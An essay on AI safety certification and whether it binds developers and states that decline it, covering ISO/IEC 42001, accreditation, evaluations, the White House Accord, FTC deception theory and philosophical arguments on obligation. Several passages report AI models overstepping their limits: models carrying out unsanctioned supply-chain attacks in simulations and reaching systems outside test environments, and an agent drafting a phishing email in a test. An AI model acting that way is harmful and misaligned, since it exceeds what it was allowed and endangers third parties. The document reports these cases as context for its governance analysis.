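# Whether AI safety certification binds developers and states that decline it

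## What AI safety certification is and what it means to decline it

In AI safety certification, an independent certifier checks an AI developer or one of its products against a standard, which is a published set of requirements. If the developer or product meets the standard, the certifier issues a certificate saying so. Certifiers have long audited firms for quality management and information security, but the first international standard for managing AI appeared only in December 2023.

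Most AI certification is voluntary. European Union law will require a third party to assess some high-risk systems before they can be sold, but Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* gives December 2027 as the new date for the group that includes biometric identification. In other cases, a developer seeks a certificate because its customers want one, or goes without. Some frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) and some states also refuse to sign safety codes, keep models from testers, or reject an evaluator's right to judge them. A holdout is a developer or state that declines a procedure others accept.

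### From a requirement to somebody's trust

A buyer or regulator who accepts a certificate relies on the work of three other organisations without repeating it. A standards body writes the requirements, a certifier checks whether the applicant meets them, and an accreditor, often authorised by a government, checks whether the certifier is competent and impartial.

*AI Certification*, by Kuch and Kirmes of Germany's accreditation body, explains the accreditor's job in terms of trade. If an accreditor vouches for a certifier, other countries can treat its certificates as equal to their own, and the certified company avoids paying for the same assessment twice. Every part of this system costs money before it earns any. Experts sit on committees, certifiers train auditors, and applicants put their records in order. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Artificial Intelligence Certification* (2024),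 the work of an expert group convened at the University of Toronto, concludes that nobody makes these investments without a reasonable sign of demand.

Whether an assessment can count as certification depends on who carries it out. A developer that checks itself carries out a first-party assessment, or self-assessment. A customer that inspects its supplier carries out a second-party assessment. Certification requires a third party, independent of both. An internal audit remains internal even when an outside firm runs it on the company's behalf.

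Companies' web pages blur these differences. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* displays a badge for its AI management certificate in the same row as one that reads "Level One Self-Assessment". The text describes the products covered by the second badge as "evaluated" by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body that runs a public registry. xAI, the developer of Grok, has been in the same registry since January 2026. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Listings for xAI* shows a questionnaire about security controls with yes, no and not-applicable answers, which may be accurate but are self-reported.

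### One certificate from end to end

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, announced on 13 January 2025 that it had a certificate for its AI management system. The certificate is based on ISO/IEC 42001, *Information technology* (2023). The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a non-governmental body in Geneva, wrote this standard jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC).

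The requirements apply to an organisation, which must adopt an AI policy and say who is responsible for what. It must set criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones, assess its risks against them, and choose controls. It must also have a process for assessing how its systems could affect individuals and societies, including through foreseeable misuse. It then writes a "statement of applicability", which lists the controls it considers necessary and gives its reasons for including some and leaving out others. Finally, it must carry out internal audits and management reviews and correct any failures found.

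Private certifiers, not ISO, audit against these requirements, as Anda Bologa of the think tank CEPA points out. Schellman, an American compliance firm, certified Anthropic, and the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB) accredited Schellman. According to ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI management systems*, ANAB opened its programme for this standard in January 2024. Schellman became the first certifier to complete it that September (Schellman, 2024).

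An accreditor reviews a certifier's paperwork and also observes its assessments. Britain's accreditor, UKAS, ran a pilot in which it witnessed certifiers' assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India, with seven certifiers in the first group and twelve more after them. The British Standards Institution was the first to succeed, a result BSI (2025) announced in November. A certifier can be accredited by more than one body. BSI (2026) reported in March that it had American accreditation as well as British and Dutch.

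ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification* (2025), numbered ISO/IEC 42006, contains the AI-specific rules for certifiers. It appeared in July 2025, about nine months after Schellman's accreditation and six months after Anthropic's announcement. Until then, the published rules were the general ones for certifying any management system.

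Under the newer rules, a certifier may not advise its certification clients on AI management or run their internal audits. It also may not outsource the work. Each auditor needs at least four years' practical experience in information technology or data protection, at least one year of work related to AI, and 24 hours of training. One year is not much experience for auditing a frontier developer, though the audit team as a whole must also cover the client's technical field. The rules on secrecy are stricter. Before the audit, the client must declare any material it cannot show, such as source code or raw data. If the certifier concludes that it cannot do an adequate audit without that material, the audit cannot go ahead until the client arranges access.

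### What the certificate leaves open

None of this establishes that a given model is safe. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation decides what its management system covers and which risks are acceptable, and its own management approves whatever risk remains. Two developers with very different appetites for risk could therefore both hold valid certificates.

Certificates vary in what they cover, so a buyer who sees only the badge cannot tell how much of the company it applies to. OpenAI describes a system that covers its consumer and business products and models. The certificate that Microsoft announced for its Azure cloud business covers Azure AI Foundry Models and Security Copilot.

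The Schwartz Reisman Institute goes further, arguing that early AI management standards specified how an organisation should make decisions but not whether those decisions should serve safety, efficiency or profit. It argues that only governments have the standing to set that aim. Leaving the aim open lets the same standard serve both a hospital and a video company, but it also means that certification does not guarantee any fixed level of safety.

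ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to state on the certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services. This guards against the likely misreading that an auditor has approved the product itself, but publicity tends to overlook the distinction. IBM presented its own certificate as an extra layer of trust for anyone who builds with Granite, its family of models. That claim is defensible if it means that Granite comes from a managed process, but a customer would be wrong to conclude that an auditor approved the model.

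Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. An October report examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued such an attack during an incident at the institute. OpenAI and Anthropic both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Neither finding shows that an auditor made a mistake, because a company can identify a risk, record it, treat it in the prescribed way and still ship a model that misbehaves.

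Kuch and Kirmes think product certification procedures can handle AI systems, but that the measurements needed to certify a model directly are missing. There is no agreed threshold at which a model counts as "robust", and no agreed standard test for it. For complex models they therefore call management certificates the only available "trust anchor". That conclusion suits the interests of an accreditation body, but the gap they describe is real, and newer products have only started to fill it. In October 2026 BSI launched a test of finished chatbots and similar applications, which covers qualities such as factual consistency and toxicity, and a certificate for how the maker of a particular AI product manages its risks. Biometric Update warns that none of these services can substitute for another. Neither BSI scheme would show a regulator that a frontier model is safe to release.

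### Evaluation, which ends in a report

Frontier models mostly undergo evaluation rather than certification. Testers find out what a model can do, how it behaves, or whether its safeguards hold. Governments have an advantage over private certifiers in this work. CEPA's *Britain sets AI safety standards* notes that government institutes can draw on national security information that developers do not have.

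AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024) states that the institute is not a regulator, does not set out to designate any system "safe", and takes no responsibility for a developer's decision to release. The institute also keeps the details of its methods confidential so that developers cannot tune a model to the test. The reason is sound, but this confidentiality makes an evaluation nearly the reverse of a certification, where the applicant can read every requirement in advance.

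An evaluation produces a finding. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes that model as a step up from earlier ones at cyberattack tasks, which is a comparison and implies no pass mark. The non-profit tester METR produced a similar finding for the 2023 AI safety summit, when it set an AI agent the task of stealing a student volunteer's login details. The agent researched its target and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Readers learn how far the agent got, but somebody else has to decide whether that is too far.

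At present, the developer usually decides what follows from an evaluator's finding. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that each of the company policies it first studied relied on capability thresholds, such as the point at which a model could help someone develop a biological weapon. An evaluator can show that a model has crossed a threshold, but the developer set the threshold and the response to crossing it. If a regulator or a large buyer began to treat the evaluator's finding as settling whether a model may be released, the evaluator would in effect have become a certifier, however it describes its own role.

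### Five ways of declining

A company without a certificate has not necessarily declined one. Before September 2024 ANAB had accredited nobody to issue certificates under ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO itself calls the adoption of an AI management system a strategic decision for the organisation. Declining takes an offer, and others who have accepted it. It comes in five forms:

- Not signing. Meta refused in July 2025 to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.
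- Signing in part. xAI signed the safety and security chapter of that code and left out the rest.
- Refusing a tester access. A developer might keep back source code that its ISO/IEC 42001 auditor needs, and so stop the audit.
- Choosing a rival certifier. Microsoft obtained its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate from a firm called Mastermind, where Anthropic and IBM used Schellman.
- Denying that a body has any standing. In September 2025 a White House adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to govern AI centrally.

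The Microsoft case is harmless, because both certifiers are accredited and work from the same standard. Using a certifier that no accreditor had examined would be more worrying. BSI has warned of a "wild west" of such providers, according to *BSI first to gain UKAS and RvA accreditation to certify ISO/IEC 42001*, though BSI itself sells accredited certification. The distinction between accredited and unaccredited certifiers is also less sharp in practice. A-LIGN, another American certifier, issued a certificate to the video company Synthesia before ANAB had accredited A-LIGN, and the certificate later became an accredited one.

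Signing a commitment does not guarantee that a company will keep it either. By December 2025, twenty companies had agreed to publish frontier safety policies under commitments first made at a summit in Seoul, and METR counted twelve companies that had published one. When a company signs and does not deliver, others can at least hold it to its word, which they cannot do with Meta on the European code because Meta did not sign it.

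A developer can prevent outside testing by refusing access only if it keeps its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private. Once the weights are published, anyone with enough computing power can run the model and test it. AISI has measured the cyber capabilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The five forms also differ in how much the holdout concedes. A developer that withholds its source code may think the standard is good and the auditor competent, but fear a leak. One that signs a single chapter accepts that the code's drafters can ask something of it, but disputes how much. The American position in the Security Council concedes less. It objects to who is asking, so no improvement to the text of a standard would answer it. An argument that works against one of these holdouts may therefore fail against another.

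ISO/IEC 42001 contains no penalty for a company that never applies, and AISI leaves release decisions to developers. Under these documents, those who decline miss out only on a certificate or a test report. But regulators write laws around standards, buyers require certificates in their contracts, and people who accept a procedure often believe that those who don't are doing something wrong. Declining may therefore have consequences that the documents don't mention.

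## What it means for a certification to bind someone

People call a safety commitment "binding" when a court would enforce it, when a company has given its word, when the consequences of refusing would be too severe, or when refusing would be wrong. A certification procedure can bind a developer in one of these senses but not the others. To tell them apart, it helps to ask whom the commitment binds, what counts as a breach, and who may complain of one.

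### Four senses of "binding"

A legal duty binds everyone the law covers, whether or not they agreed to it. Someone breaches it by failing to do what the law requires, as a court reads it. A regulator or prosecutor usually brings the complaint, though some laws let an injured person sue. In June 2026, for example, the US Commerce Department used export-control powers to order the suspension of Anthropic's model Fable 5 within days of its public release, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The order did not depend on any pledge Anthropic had made.

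A promise binds only the person who made it. If they break it, the person they made it to is the one entitled to complain, and that person can also release them from it. A contract is a promise that a court will enforce, and companies that seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate sign one with their certifier.

Promises work best when the terms are plain. In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that allowed its corporate restructuring to go ahead. One term gave its non-profit foundation a year to appoint a director who did not also sit on the board of the for-profit company. The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a campaign site hostile to the company, calls this the bare minimum but concedes that the foundation appointed one about six weeks before the deadline.

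Certification binds a developer or state by practical necessity when refusing it is lawful and breaks no promise, but would mean losing something the refuser cannot do without, such as customers who buy only from certified suppliers. Customers who go elsewhere have no grievance against the refuser, and the necessity would disappear if enough of them stopped caring about certificates.

A moral reason applies to anyone in the relevant situation. A company whose product could kill people has a reason to test it even if no law or customer demands a test. It acts wrongly if it skips the test without a better reason not to run it. The people it endangers have the strongest complaint, and others may criticise it too, but a moral complaint doesn't give anyone the power to compel the company.

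These senses overlap, since breaking a promise is usually also a moral wrong, and a contract creates a legal duty. They still differ, because endangering strangers is wrong even for someone who never promised not to do it.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term Trump told federal agencies that day to use for AI.) Infosecurity Magazine lists the companies as Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The chief executives signed for every company except OpenAI, whose president, Greg Brockman, signed instead. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside a test environment.

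The accord describes four layers of controls for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that problems get fixed.
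- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls operate as intended.
- An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The external audit comes closest to certification, but Business Standard points out that the accord sets up no common auditor or single test method. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counts the free choice of auditor as a strength because it avoids government licensing. The audit's weakness is that it checks whether controls work "as intended" by the developer, so a company with modest controls that work could pass an audit that a company with ambitious but less reliable controls would fail.

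The accord creates no legal duty. The law firm Baker Botts, in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), finds no formal enforcement mechanism in it, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, called the commitments voluntary. It also contains nothing that would put those who refuse at a disadvantage.

Whether the companies promised anything is less clear. A former official of CFIUS, the US committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that they mostly did not. In the pact, the signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers. A government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, the former official says, because nobody could show such a statement to be false. By law, CFIUS agreements must be effective,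 verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The former official finds the word "will" only where the companies commit to meeting regularly about standards.

That reading leaves out the companies' statement, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), that they are "committed to doing this" regardless of whether anyone requires it. By ordinary standards that is a promise, though a vague one. If a company broke it, the other signatories, including Trump, could complain. Customers and the public have a weaker claim, since the accord refers to building trust with them but gives them no part in enforcing it.

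A reporter asked Trump whether the agreement was binding, and he answered "morally", according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). He could have meant that the six leaders are obligated because they gave their word, which would apply only to their own companies. He could also have meant that they are obligated because unchecked models endanger people. That obligation would apply to every frontier developer and would have existed before anyone signed. The accord's text somewhat supports this wider reading, since the signatories call the controls critical to a safe future for everyone.

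On 3 December 2026 the administration's AI task force met the companies again, and they agreed on some dates. The White House listed SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI, which the accord had listed. CNA (2026) reported that the companies agreed that by 31 December they would form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date each company "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance.

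These dates make the promise easier to test. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a commentary written before the December meeting, criticised the 308-word accord for setting no deadlines or consequences and naming no auditors. From 1 January anyone can ask whether Meta has hired an auditor. The commitment about the board committee remains weak, because a company that only aims to hold a meeting can miss the date and still claim to have kept its promise. CNA's account mentions no penalty for missing any of the dates.

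### Developers that did not sign

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the leaders of Microsoft and AMD, two Palantir executives and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the September meeting without signing. The accord places no legal duty on their companies, and they have made no promise under it. But if the controls are necessary because of danger to the public, Microsoft has as much moral reason to adopt them as Google does, though that would not settle whether Microsoft must also defer to the particular procedure that six other companies chose.

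According to the Cato Institute, if a new frontier developer ignored the accord, a court might still come to treat the four layers as the custom of the industry. Someone harmed by the developer's model would sue for negligence and cite the accord as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. The accord legally bound nobody when six people signed it, but in that case it would help define a legal duty for a company that never signed.

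Cato notes that this would need to play out in court, which takes time. The claimant would also have weak evidence of a custom, because there are only six signatories, one of them is a chipmaker, and Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Proof that developers actually use outside auditors would be much stronger, and the first such evidence may come after the December deadline.

Legislation would be a more direct way to bind those who decline certification. The accord says it may one day make sense to write the four layers into law. AI Central says the signatories already operate all four, and objects that such a law would make smaller rivals pay to meet rules the signatories drafted.

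General law still applies to AI companies whether or not they sign the accord. Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under President Biden, called the accord "laughably toothless" in WBOI's *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (2026). She argued that the laws against deception, hacking and selling defective products already cover these companies. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*, her successor, Andrew Ferguson, has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests hack someone.

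### When a broken pledge counts as deception

The FTC, the US consumer protection regulator, can sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices without any law about AI safety. The Cato Institute repeats an argument that this power gives the accord some force, because the companies made their commitments in public and the FTC could therefore punish one that broke them.

Suppose a company with no outside auditor tells the public that one checks its safety controls, and some customers choose its product partly because of that claim. The company has misled those customers, which the law forbids even though no law required it to have an auditor. The duty applies to what the company says about its safety measures, so it could have complied either by hiring an auditor or by never mentioning one.

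Under the policy the FTC has followed since 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers and matters to their choices. A signatory could contest both points. It would be hard to prove that a company's controls were not "robust", and Cato asks which agency or document would decide. A company that sincerely meant to hire an auditor by 31 December and ran late has a better defence than one that never intended to. Many chatbot users have never heard of the accord, so the FTC might struggle to show that it affected their choice. It would have stronger evidence from a bank that bought access to a model after reading the accord.

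The theory fits how the agency describes its work. Ferguson said in August that its AI enforcement had focused on companies that promise more in their marketing than their products deliver, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, reads a policy statement the agency proposed in July as a "fairly aggressive theory" of its power to police AI models for deception.

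In October the FTC subpoenaed two of the signatories, Anthropic and OpenAI. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the subpoenas cover marketing materials as well as safety incidents and safeguards. But the investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and the accord did not exist then. The investigation shows that the agency is willing to examine what these companies tell the public, but not whether it would sue over this pledge. Khan doubts that it would seriously investigate executives who have private lunches with the president. States can also sue, and eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October.

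If the deception argument is right, it has the odd result that a signatory faces more legal risk than a holdout that behaves the same way. Suppose both reach January 2027 without an external auditor. The public faces the same risk from both, because nobody outside either company has checked its controls. But only the signatory told the public it would hire an auditor, so only the signatory has broken a pledge that the FTC could sue over. A cautious lawyer might advise a company to do the safety work without signing, or to sign only after changing every "will" to "will aim to".

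The holdout's advantage is smaller than this suggests. Declining to sign protects a company from a deception claim only if it also says nothing else in public about its safety practices, and large developers rarely stay silent. Microsoft did not sign the accord but publishes its own safety framework, which the FTC could also compare with its conduct. Signing might also help a company in a negligence case. Cato expects the audits to help courts tell a reckless developer from one that had a true accident, but says nobody knows whether a good audit would dissuade the government from suing. Signing may therefore raise a company's risk of facing a deception claim while lowering its risk of losing a negligence case.

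### How far companies have kept earlier pledges

A predecessor of the accord was a set of eight voluntary commitments, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting, that the Biden White House began collecting from AI companies in July 2023. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies that signed. The commitments did not specify what would count as fulfilling them, so the researchers divided the text into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company earned a point on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence for it. Two scorers worked independently and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

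The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with an average of 17% and 11 of the 16 scoring zero. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the company scores it reports work out at 17%.) They did best on watermarking, at 92%, partly because companies that made no audio or image models passed automatically.

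The study is better evidence on whether an outsider could tell if a company had kept its word than on whether the company kept it or the pledge changed anything. For about half of the indicators, an outsider could not tell. A company could score low without breaking its word, because the companies had promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and a firm has good reason to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. The pledge also may not explain a high score, since all 16 companies reported what their models can do, which they would have done anyway to sell them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and suggest that companies report on their progress after, say, six months.

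A more specific pledge makes a breach easier to see. By late 2025, eight of the twenty Seoul signatories had not published the safety framework they promised, and *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that the eight included all three Chinese companies. The frameworks that did appear are often so vague that it is difficult to determine whether a company has kept its commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, since those industries have had decades of practice.

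Companies can also change their commitments. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected every public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions at seven of those developers. Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a commitment's scope, its threshold or how strongly it bound the company. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. If the 173 entirely new commitments are also counted as changes, that share falls to just under half.

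Where a company published its own account of a revision, readers of that account could identify 64% of the material changes only as part of a broad class or not at all. Weakened commitments went unidentified more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%). Google DeepMind, for example, had set a threshold at AI that substantially accelerates research, "e.g. 2x", compared with the rates of 2020–2024. The revised version dropped the number and referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement said that the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

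Zhu's percentages call for some caution because Claude models did the first round of coding and the reliability checks, on documents that include Anthropic's own policies, and no human other than Zhu coded the changes independently. When other Claude models recoded a sample, the figures changed by a few percentage points, but the direction of the findings stayed the same. Zhu also warns that an unannounced change is not evidence of an intention to hide it.

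A person who has received a promise can normally refuse to release the promiser from it. But *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that AI laboratories define what safety means, judge whether they have met their own standards, and revise their commitments unilaterally. A developer that expects to miss a target can therefore avoid a breach by lowering the target first.

The most serious case is the companies' commitment in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The public had no say in releasing the companies from these pledges. One reason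 for making a pause conditional is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead, but that was equally true when the companies made the pledges.

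## Whether those who never agreed can be under an obligation

A company that never agreed to a certification procedure has made no promise to follow it, so any obligation it has beyond what the law requires must come from another source. Political philosophers have long worked on the same problem for citizens, few of whom ever agreed to the government they live under. Socrates refused to escape execution in Athens, arguing that his long residence there amounted to an agreement to obey its laws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation*, he also argued that ignoring his sentence would mean free-riding on his fellow citizens.

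Certifiers have no courts or territory and usually no voters, so an argument that justifies a state's authority may not justify a certifier's. The argument from consent favours those who decline certification. Five other arguments are meant to show that an obligation can exist without consent.

### Consent

John Locke gave the holdout's case its classic form in 1689, in the *Second Treatise of Government*. The first two steps below are Locke's, and the other two apply them to a holdout:

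1. People are by nature free, equal and independent.
2. Nobody can come under another's political power without consenting to it.
3. The holdout has not consented.
4. So the holdout owes the authority no obedience.

Locke adds that any number of people may form a community, because doing so leaves everyone else as free as before. By the same reasoning, six AI companies may agree to outside audits, and a seventh that declines keeps whatever liberty it had.

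If developers and states cannot be bound without their consent, then it seems most citizens have no political obligations either, since hardly anyone has consented to a government. Many people believe both that most citizens have political obligations and that only consent can create them. Simmons (1979) points out in *The Principle of Fair Play* that they would then have to believe that most citizens have deliberately consented, which is not even approximately true.

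Locke argued that people who never expressly agreed to obey a government can still consent tacitly. Justice Harvard's *Lecture 8*, from a Harvard course on political philosophy, summarises this as people agreeing to obey a majority's tax laws by choosing to live in a society. David Hume replied in 1748 that one might as well say a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep consents to the captain's rule by not jumping into the sea.

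Tacit consent is even less useful for showing that a holdout is bound. Simmons thinks that going along with a scheme counts as consent only when it is a response to a clear choice, and a developer that is offered such a choice and declines has plainly not consented. The developer may have tacitly accepted the laws of the countries where it sells its products, but that would not bind it to a private certifier that those laws never mention.

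The other response is to give up the belief that most citizens have political obligations. *Obligation, political* (Simmons 2019) describes sceptics who do so even for just states, and Simmons is one of them. Someone who owes a state no obedience can still have strong moral reasons to do much of what its laws require. Locke himself thought that natural law forbade murder before any government did. At most, then, the consent argument shows that a developer or state that declines certification need not do something merely because a certifier tells it to, and it may still be wrong for either to release an untested model.

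### Fair play

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in 1955 that people can acquire obligations by benefiting from other people's restraint. John Rawls gave a fuller version in 1964, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The members of a just scheme restrict their own liberty, and the scheme benefits them only because nearly all of them do so.
2. Someone who accepts the benefit but not the restriction takes advantage of those who complied.
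3. Taking advantage of them is unfair, even for someone who never agreed to the rules.
4. So whoever accepts the benefits of the scheme owes its members a fair share of the restraint.

*Hart on Natural Rights*, a set of course notes from Pomona College, explains why Hart thought people could have an obligation without agreeing to it. When some people restrict themselves and others don't, they end up unequally free, and the obligation makes them equal again. Hart held that those who benefit from others' restraint owe the same restraint to the members who cooperate. In AI, the cooperating members would be the developers that pay for outside tests and delay their releases. They could complain about a rival that does neither but profits from the public trust their caution has earned.

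Robert Nozick attacked the principle in 1974 with an example that Simmons quotes at length. In a neighbourhood of 365 adults, residents find a public address system and assign each adult a day to run it, playing records and telling stories. One resident, whose turn comes after 138 days, has sometimes opened a window to listen and has laughed at a few of the stories. Nozick thinks this resident has no obligation to take the turn, especially if they would rather have no broadcasts than give up a day. Otherwise, he argues, any group could oblige its neighbours to contribute by giving them things they never asked for.

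Simmons answers that the resident has only received the benefit, whereas Rawls's principle applies to people who accept one. Accepting a benefit means either trying to get it or taking it willingly and knowingly. Suppose the same neighbours vote to dig a well, and a resident called Jones refuses to contribute. Once the well is dug, Jones takes water home from it every night. Jones never consented to the scheme but has accepted its benefits, so Jones owes a share of the cost.

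This rescues the principle by narrowing it considerably. Many benefits, such as a clean street or public trust in an industry, are what Simmons calls "open", meaning that people can't avoid them without rearranging their lives. People who merely go about their business among open benefits usually haven't accepted them. Simmons compares Willie, a tenant who enjoys a tidy neighbourhood but won't help to tidy it, with Sam, a salesman who works there all day. Residents might call Willie a free rider, but they would look ridiculous if they told Sam to weed, and Simmons sees no relevant difference between the two.

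A holdout that happens to operate in a trusted industry is in Sam's position, while the position of one that quietly builds its product with safety tools the signatories paid for and share among themselves is closer to Jones's.

In *Presumptive Benefit, Fairness, and Political Obligation*, Klosko (1987) argues that Nozick's examples persuade only because the goods in them are trivial. Suppose a small territory's neighbours announce that they will massacre its inhabitants, who respond by introducing compulsory military service. One inhabitant would rather carry on as usual. Klosko thinks this person is obliged to serve, despite never having asked for protection. In his view, merely receiving a benefit is enough to create an obligation if the benefit is indispensable to an acceptable life, clearly worth its cost to the community, and part of a scheme that distributes burdens fairly.

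The requirement that a scheme be worth its burdens excludes schemes that have little chance of working. Klosko denies that the defenders of the Alamo, surrounded by an overwhelming army, could have obligated a dissenter to stay and fight. A testing scheme that rarely detects dangerous models would also fail this requirement, however sincerely its members believed in it.

Critics suspect that Klosko's account no longer rests on fairness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Obligation* reports the objection that he has shifted attention from enjoying a benefit to the importance of the good, which suggests a natural duty to help supply essential goods. Klosko's earlier answer is that the obligation still depends on what others do. This seems right up to a point. If no other developer submitted to testing, one that declined would not be taking advantage of anyone, although it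 might still endanger the public.

### Contributing in one's own way

A developer could accept all of this and still offer to contribute differently, by running its own tests instead of taking someone else's. The philosophers Jiafeng Zhu and Brookes Brown defend this kind of freedom. In an example they both discuss, John runs on paths that his neighbours clean every Saturday. He refuses to help but bakes them cakes every week, which they enjoy.

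Klosko (2025), in *Fair Play and Discretionary Response*, does not object to John but thinks that indispensable goods are different. Suppose, for example, that Alicia's country requires two years of military service, and she offers to make documentaries about the army instead. People tend to overrate their own contributions and to judge in their own favour, so Alicia is poorly placed to decide whether a film is worth as much as two years of service. If everyone had the same freedom, the country might also end up with few soldiers.

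Klosko's list of indispensable goods includes protection from deadly infectious diseases. If outside testing keeps models from helping someone make a pathogen, developers that refuse it are in much the same position as Alicia. It is harder to argue that a certificate for orderly record-keeping is indispensable.

The people who run a scheme have biases too. Klosko therefore wants a democratic procedure to settle the value of a contribution, rather than asking who is right about it. He shows why the procedure matters with another example, in which Clara's neighbours spend a weekend trimming the trees and then demand that she repay them by painting the firehouse red. Even if her work is no harder than theirs, they chose their own task and gave her no say in hers.

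A developer whose competitors drafted a code without it is closer to Clara's position than to Alicia's. It may still owe something for the benefit it receives, but fair play gives it less reason to contribute in exactly the form they chose. A code that a legislature adopted after hearing from all sides would be harder to refuse on this ground.

### A duty to support just institutions

Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, defends an argument that relies on neither consent nor benefits. It develops Rawls's idea of a natural duty, one that people have whatever they may have said or done:

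1. Everyone has a duty to pursue justice.
2. People who pursue it separately disagree about what it requires and may fight over it, so they need institutions.
3. An institution can do justice among a group of people only if most of them accept its supervision.
4. So the people whose claims an institution exists to settle owe it their compliance, provided that it is just, effective and the one body singled out for the task.

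For certification, justice would presumably require developers not to expose the public to dangers they could have found and removed. An institution that makes developers look for those dangers would then have a claim on every developer, including those that dislike it.

Simmons objected that people cannot simply force an institution on someone, however just it is. He imagined an institute in Montana that finds jobs for philosophers and distributes its benefits justly. If it expanded eastward and asked him for dues, he thinks he would owe it nothing.

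Waldron replies that the institute runs its own affairs justly, but that it would also need to be doing something that justice demands, and justice does not demand job placement for philosophers. If the institute helped homeless people who were entitled to more than they were getting, and no other organisation was dealing with the problem, Waldron thinks we might have to send it a cheque for whatever amount it set. He admits that this conclusion is uncomfortable, but suspects that some of the discomfort comes from our bad faith about justice.

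That still leaves the problem of rivals. Two schemes can both be just and make incompatible demands, as when one would have everyone drive on the left and the other on the right. Waldron therefore requires a reason to recognise one body over its competitors, which could be that it already dominates the field or has more popular support. Popular support is a kind of nomination here and not a promise, so it can affect the duties of people who never gave it. (Whether a certifier deserves that support is a further matter.)

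No AI certification body yet stands out in this way. Several accredited firms issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and the White House Accord lets each company choose its own auditor. For now, Waldron's argument supports at most a duty to use some competent certifier.

In 1985 French agents bombed the *Rainbow Warrior*, a Greenpeace ship, in Auckland harbour, and French officials then obstructed the investigation. They had never promised to respect New Zealand's courts and had gained little or nothing from them, yet most people would say they acted wrongly. Waldron concludes that everyone has a duty not to undermine just institutions anywhere, but that only "insiders", whose claims an institution exists to settle, must also accept its decisions. A developer that declines to join a good testing scheme therefore may not bribe its evaluators, or make other companies' results worthless by leaking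 its confidential questions.

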